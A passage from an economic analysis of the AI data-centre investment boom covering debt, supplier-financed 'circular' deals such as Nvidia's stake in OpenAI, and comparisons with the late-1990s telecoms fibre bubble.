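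This is good evidence against a glut in 2026 but much weaker evidence about 2030. During a shortage, customers often reserve more than they need in case they cannot get it later. Suppose customers need 100 data centres' worth of chips and order 130. Builders build for 130 and discover the extra 30 only when customers stop reserving in advance. They cannot tell from rising rents alone which orders will last.

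### Debt

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, was worried about how much the economy depended on AI spending. In its June 2026 annual report, quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Losing*, it wrote that the investment boom "raises questions about the sustainability of the current economic expansion". It noted that the five largest hyperscalers were set to spend over $1 trillion on AI. If that spending stopped, builders and equipment makers would lose income even if every existing data centre stayed full.

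The economist Torsten Slok of Apollo was blunter in July, telling the *Washington Post* that "this AI thing better work out" or "we're going to have a problem", a remark that Zitron used for his title. Slok was describing what would happen if AI disappointed, not predicting that it would. Two weeks later, Apollo was among the partners in Nvidia's plan to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

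Some lending had become loose well before then. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that one borrower wanted a loan for 150% of a data centre's construction cost. On a building that costs $100 million, the borrower would receive $150 million and have $50 million left after construction. The lender is safe only if the finished building is worth more than $150 million, which depends on the rent tenants will pay. If rents are too low, the borrower can default without losing any of their own money.

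Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much debt there is. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the largest technology companies had financed most of the physical build-out outside their consolidated accounts. "Most" is probably an overstatement, since Bain expected five companies to report $780 billion of capex in 2026, compared with Gartner's worldwide total of nearly $1 trillion for AI. Even a smaller share could surprise investors, who may not know which company has promised to pay if a project fails.

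The best argument against a debt bubble is that the biggest AI builders have other income. Andy Wu of Harvard Business School made this argument in Harvard's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025). He thought the largest technology companies were well insulated, and that the danger depended on how much risk investors and suppliers took on. Albergotti wrote that money would not derail AI, and Marks, in *An AI ‘debt bomb’ crisis?*, called fears of a debt crisis exaggerated and the risks recoverable.

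CoreWeave's experience from mid-October tested part of this argument. Its bond yields showed that lenders had lost much of their optimism, yet it kept building and sought money from customers and suppliers. So a weak borrower can survive doubtful lenders for at least a few weeks if other companies have reasons to keep it going, though CoreWeave has not yet had to survive two years without new money.

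### When suppliers finance their customers

In *circular financing*, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. The supplier's sales rise, but it has funded part of the increase itself.

Nvidia's partnership with OpenAI is the best-known example. In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, as CIO Dive reported. The two companies' letter of intent covered at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, and Nvidia was to pay in stages as each gigawatt started up. That works out at $10 billion per gigawatt. Using Bain's construction costs, each gigawatt would go roughly like this:

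1. OpenAI arranges a data centre that costs $33 billion to $43 billion, of which $22 billion to $29 billion is for equipment.
2. Nvidia pays OpenAI $10 billion and receives a stake in the company.
3. OpenAI, or a cloud company that builds for it, buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the sale as revenue.
4. Other investors and lenders provide the remaining $23 billion to $33 billion.
5. OpenAI sells AI services and uses the income to pay for the data centre.

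The $100 billion was a ceiling. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round in which Nvidia's part was $30 billion.

Nvidia risks less in such a deal than it appears to. Suppose it sells $25 billion of chips for one of these data centres, and they cost a quarter of that, $6.25 billion, to make. Even if its $10 billion stake becomes worthless, Nvidia is still $8.75 billion ahead. The other investors and lenders would bear most of the loss. Nvidia's investment may also have reassured them, although Nvidia, unlike them, stood to profit from selling the chips.

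Cloud companies have similar arrangements with AI model companies. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, which rents their computing power, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. According to the comment on the IEEE ComSoc article, OpenAI and Anthropic made up about half of the order backlogs of Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft's cloud businesses in early 2026. A cloud company can therefore report a gain on its stake, growing sales and a larger backlog, all from the success of one customer. If that customer ran out of money, the cloud company's sales, its backlog and the value of its stake would all fall.

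The usual defence is that suppliers have always helped customers to buy. A carmaker, for example, lends money to a driver, who repays it from wages, and the sale is real. The defence depends on whether the customer has income from another source. Suppose a model company receives $10 from its chip supplier and owes $25 for computing power. If its users pay it $40, it can cover that bill without the supplier, but if they pay it only $5, it needs new investment every year.

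Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 suggests that much of the demand is real. Zitron described the industry as investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make "single-digit billions" some day, and Anthropic's revenue makes that look out of date unless he meant profit. But some of Anthropic's customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money. Revenue from a bank's IT department is stronger evidence of end demand than the same amount from a start-up that will close if it can't raise more.

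Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the bubble label in November 2025. "From our vantage point, we see something very different", he said, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Here's why concerns about an AI bubble are bigger than ever* (2025). By August 2026 Nvidia was helping to arrange finance on a much larger scale, through the $500 billion plan with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR.

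The plan is less circular than the OpenAI deal if most of the money comes from outside Nvidia. SiliconANGLE's *Did Nvidia’s Jensen Huang just make the AI buildout too big* (2026) had argued shortly before that an AI bubble would pop if supply grew faster than paying demand and "financing stops bridging the gap". The new money makes it less likely for now that financing will stop, but it doesn't keep supply from outgrowing demand, and it could widen the eventual gap by paying for more data centres. $500 billion would cover only a twelfth of the $6 trillion that Gartner expects providers to spend from 2027 through 2030.

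### The telecoms build-out of the late 1990s

People who expect AI investors to lose money while AI itself succeeds often point to the telecoms boom. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Executives at WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but researchers later found that it was doubling about once a year. Over two years, traffic would grow more than 150-fold at the rate WorldCom claimed, but about fourfold at the rate the researchers found. Engineers had also learned to send far more data down each fibre, so the same traffic needed fewer cables.

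Suppliers financed their customers then too. Equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent telecoms companies billions of dollars to buy their products. When those customers failed, the suppliers lost the loans and future sales.

Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of it the following year for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $407 million. In 2011 the network operator Level 3 paid about $3 billion for Global Crossing, including its remaining debt. The original shareholders had lost everything, but the cables still carried traffic, and a later owner could profit from them because it had bought them cheaply. Shares also fell far beyond telecoms. The Nasdaq 100 lost 77% from its peak, according to the Goldman Sachs history that Zitron cited.

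The telecoms boom was therefore a bubble in all three senses, even though internet use kept growing throughout. The same could happen with AI, even if its use grows strongly. The Valuation Framework, in *Can TVF Pop the AI Bubble?*, made this point about railways, whose early investors paid for tracks that shaped the economy for decades. But it also warned that much AI capital spending has a "short economic clock".

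AI chips lose value much faster than fibre does. Suppose a glut lasts four years and each asset loses value evenly over its life. A $100 fibre cable that lasts 25 years would still have $84 of its value left when demand recovers. A $100 AI data centre might contain $67 of equipment that lasts five years and $33 of buildings and power connections that last twenty. After four years, about $13 of the equipment's value and $26 of the rest would remain, less than half as much as for the fibre. The equipment may be worth even less if newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

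A buyer of a failed neocloud in 2030 would thus mainly get buildings and electricity. Those could be valuable, since grid connections are scarce, but the buyer would have to buy many new chips to have a working AI business. If AI investors lose their money, they would leave less behind than Global Crossing's investors did.

The two booms also differ in their funding. Most of the money for AI comes from companies with large profits from other businesses, while many telecoms builders had little except debt and a new network. Neoclouds are more like the telecoms builders. AI chips were also in heavy use in 2026, whereas most of the new fibre was not switched on during the boom.

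The fast ageing of chips has one advantage for the companies that survive. Unused fibre stayed in the ground and held down prices for years, but if AI providers stopped buying chips, most of the surplus would be obsolete within about five years, and rents could then recover.
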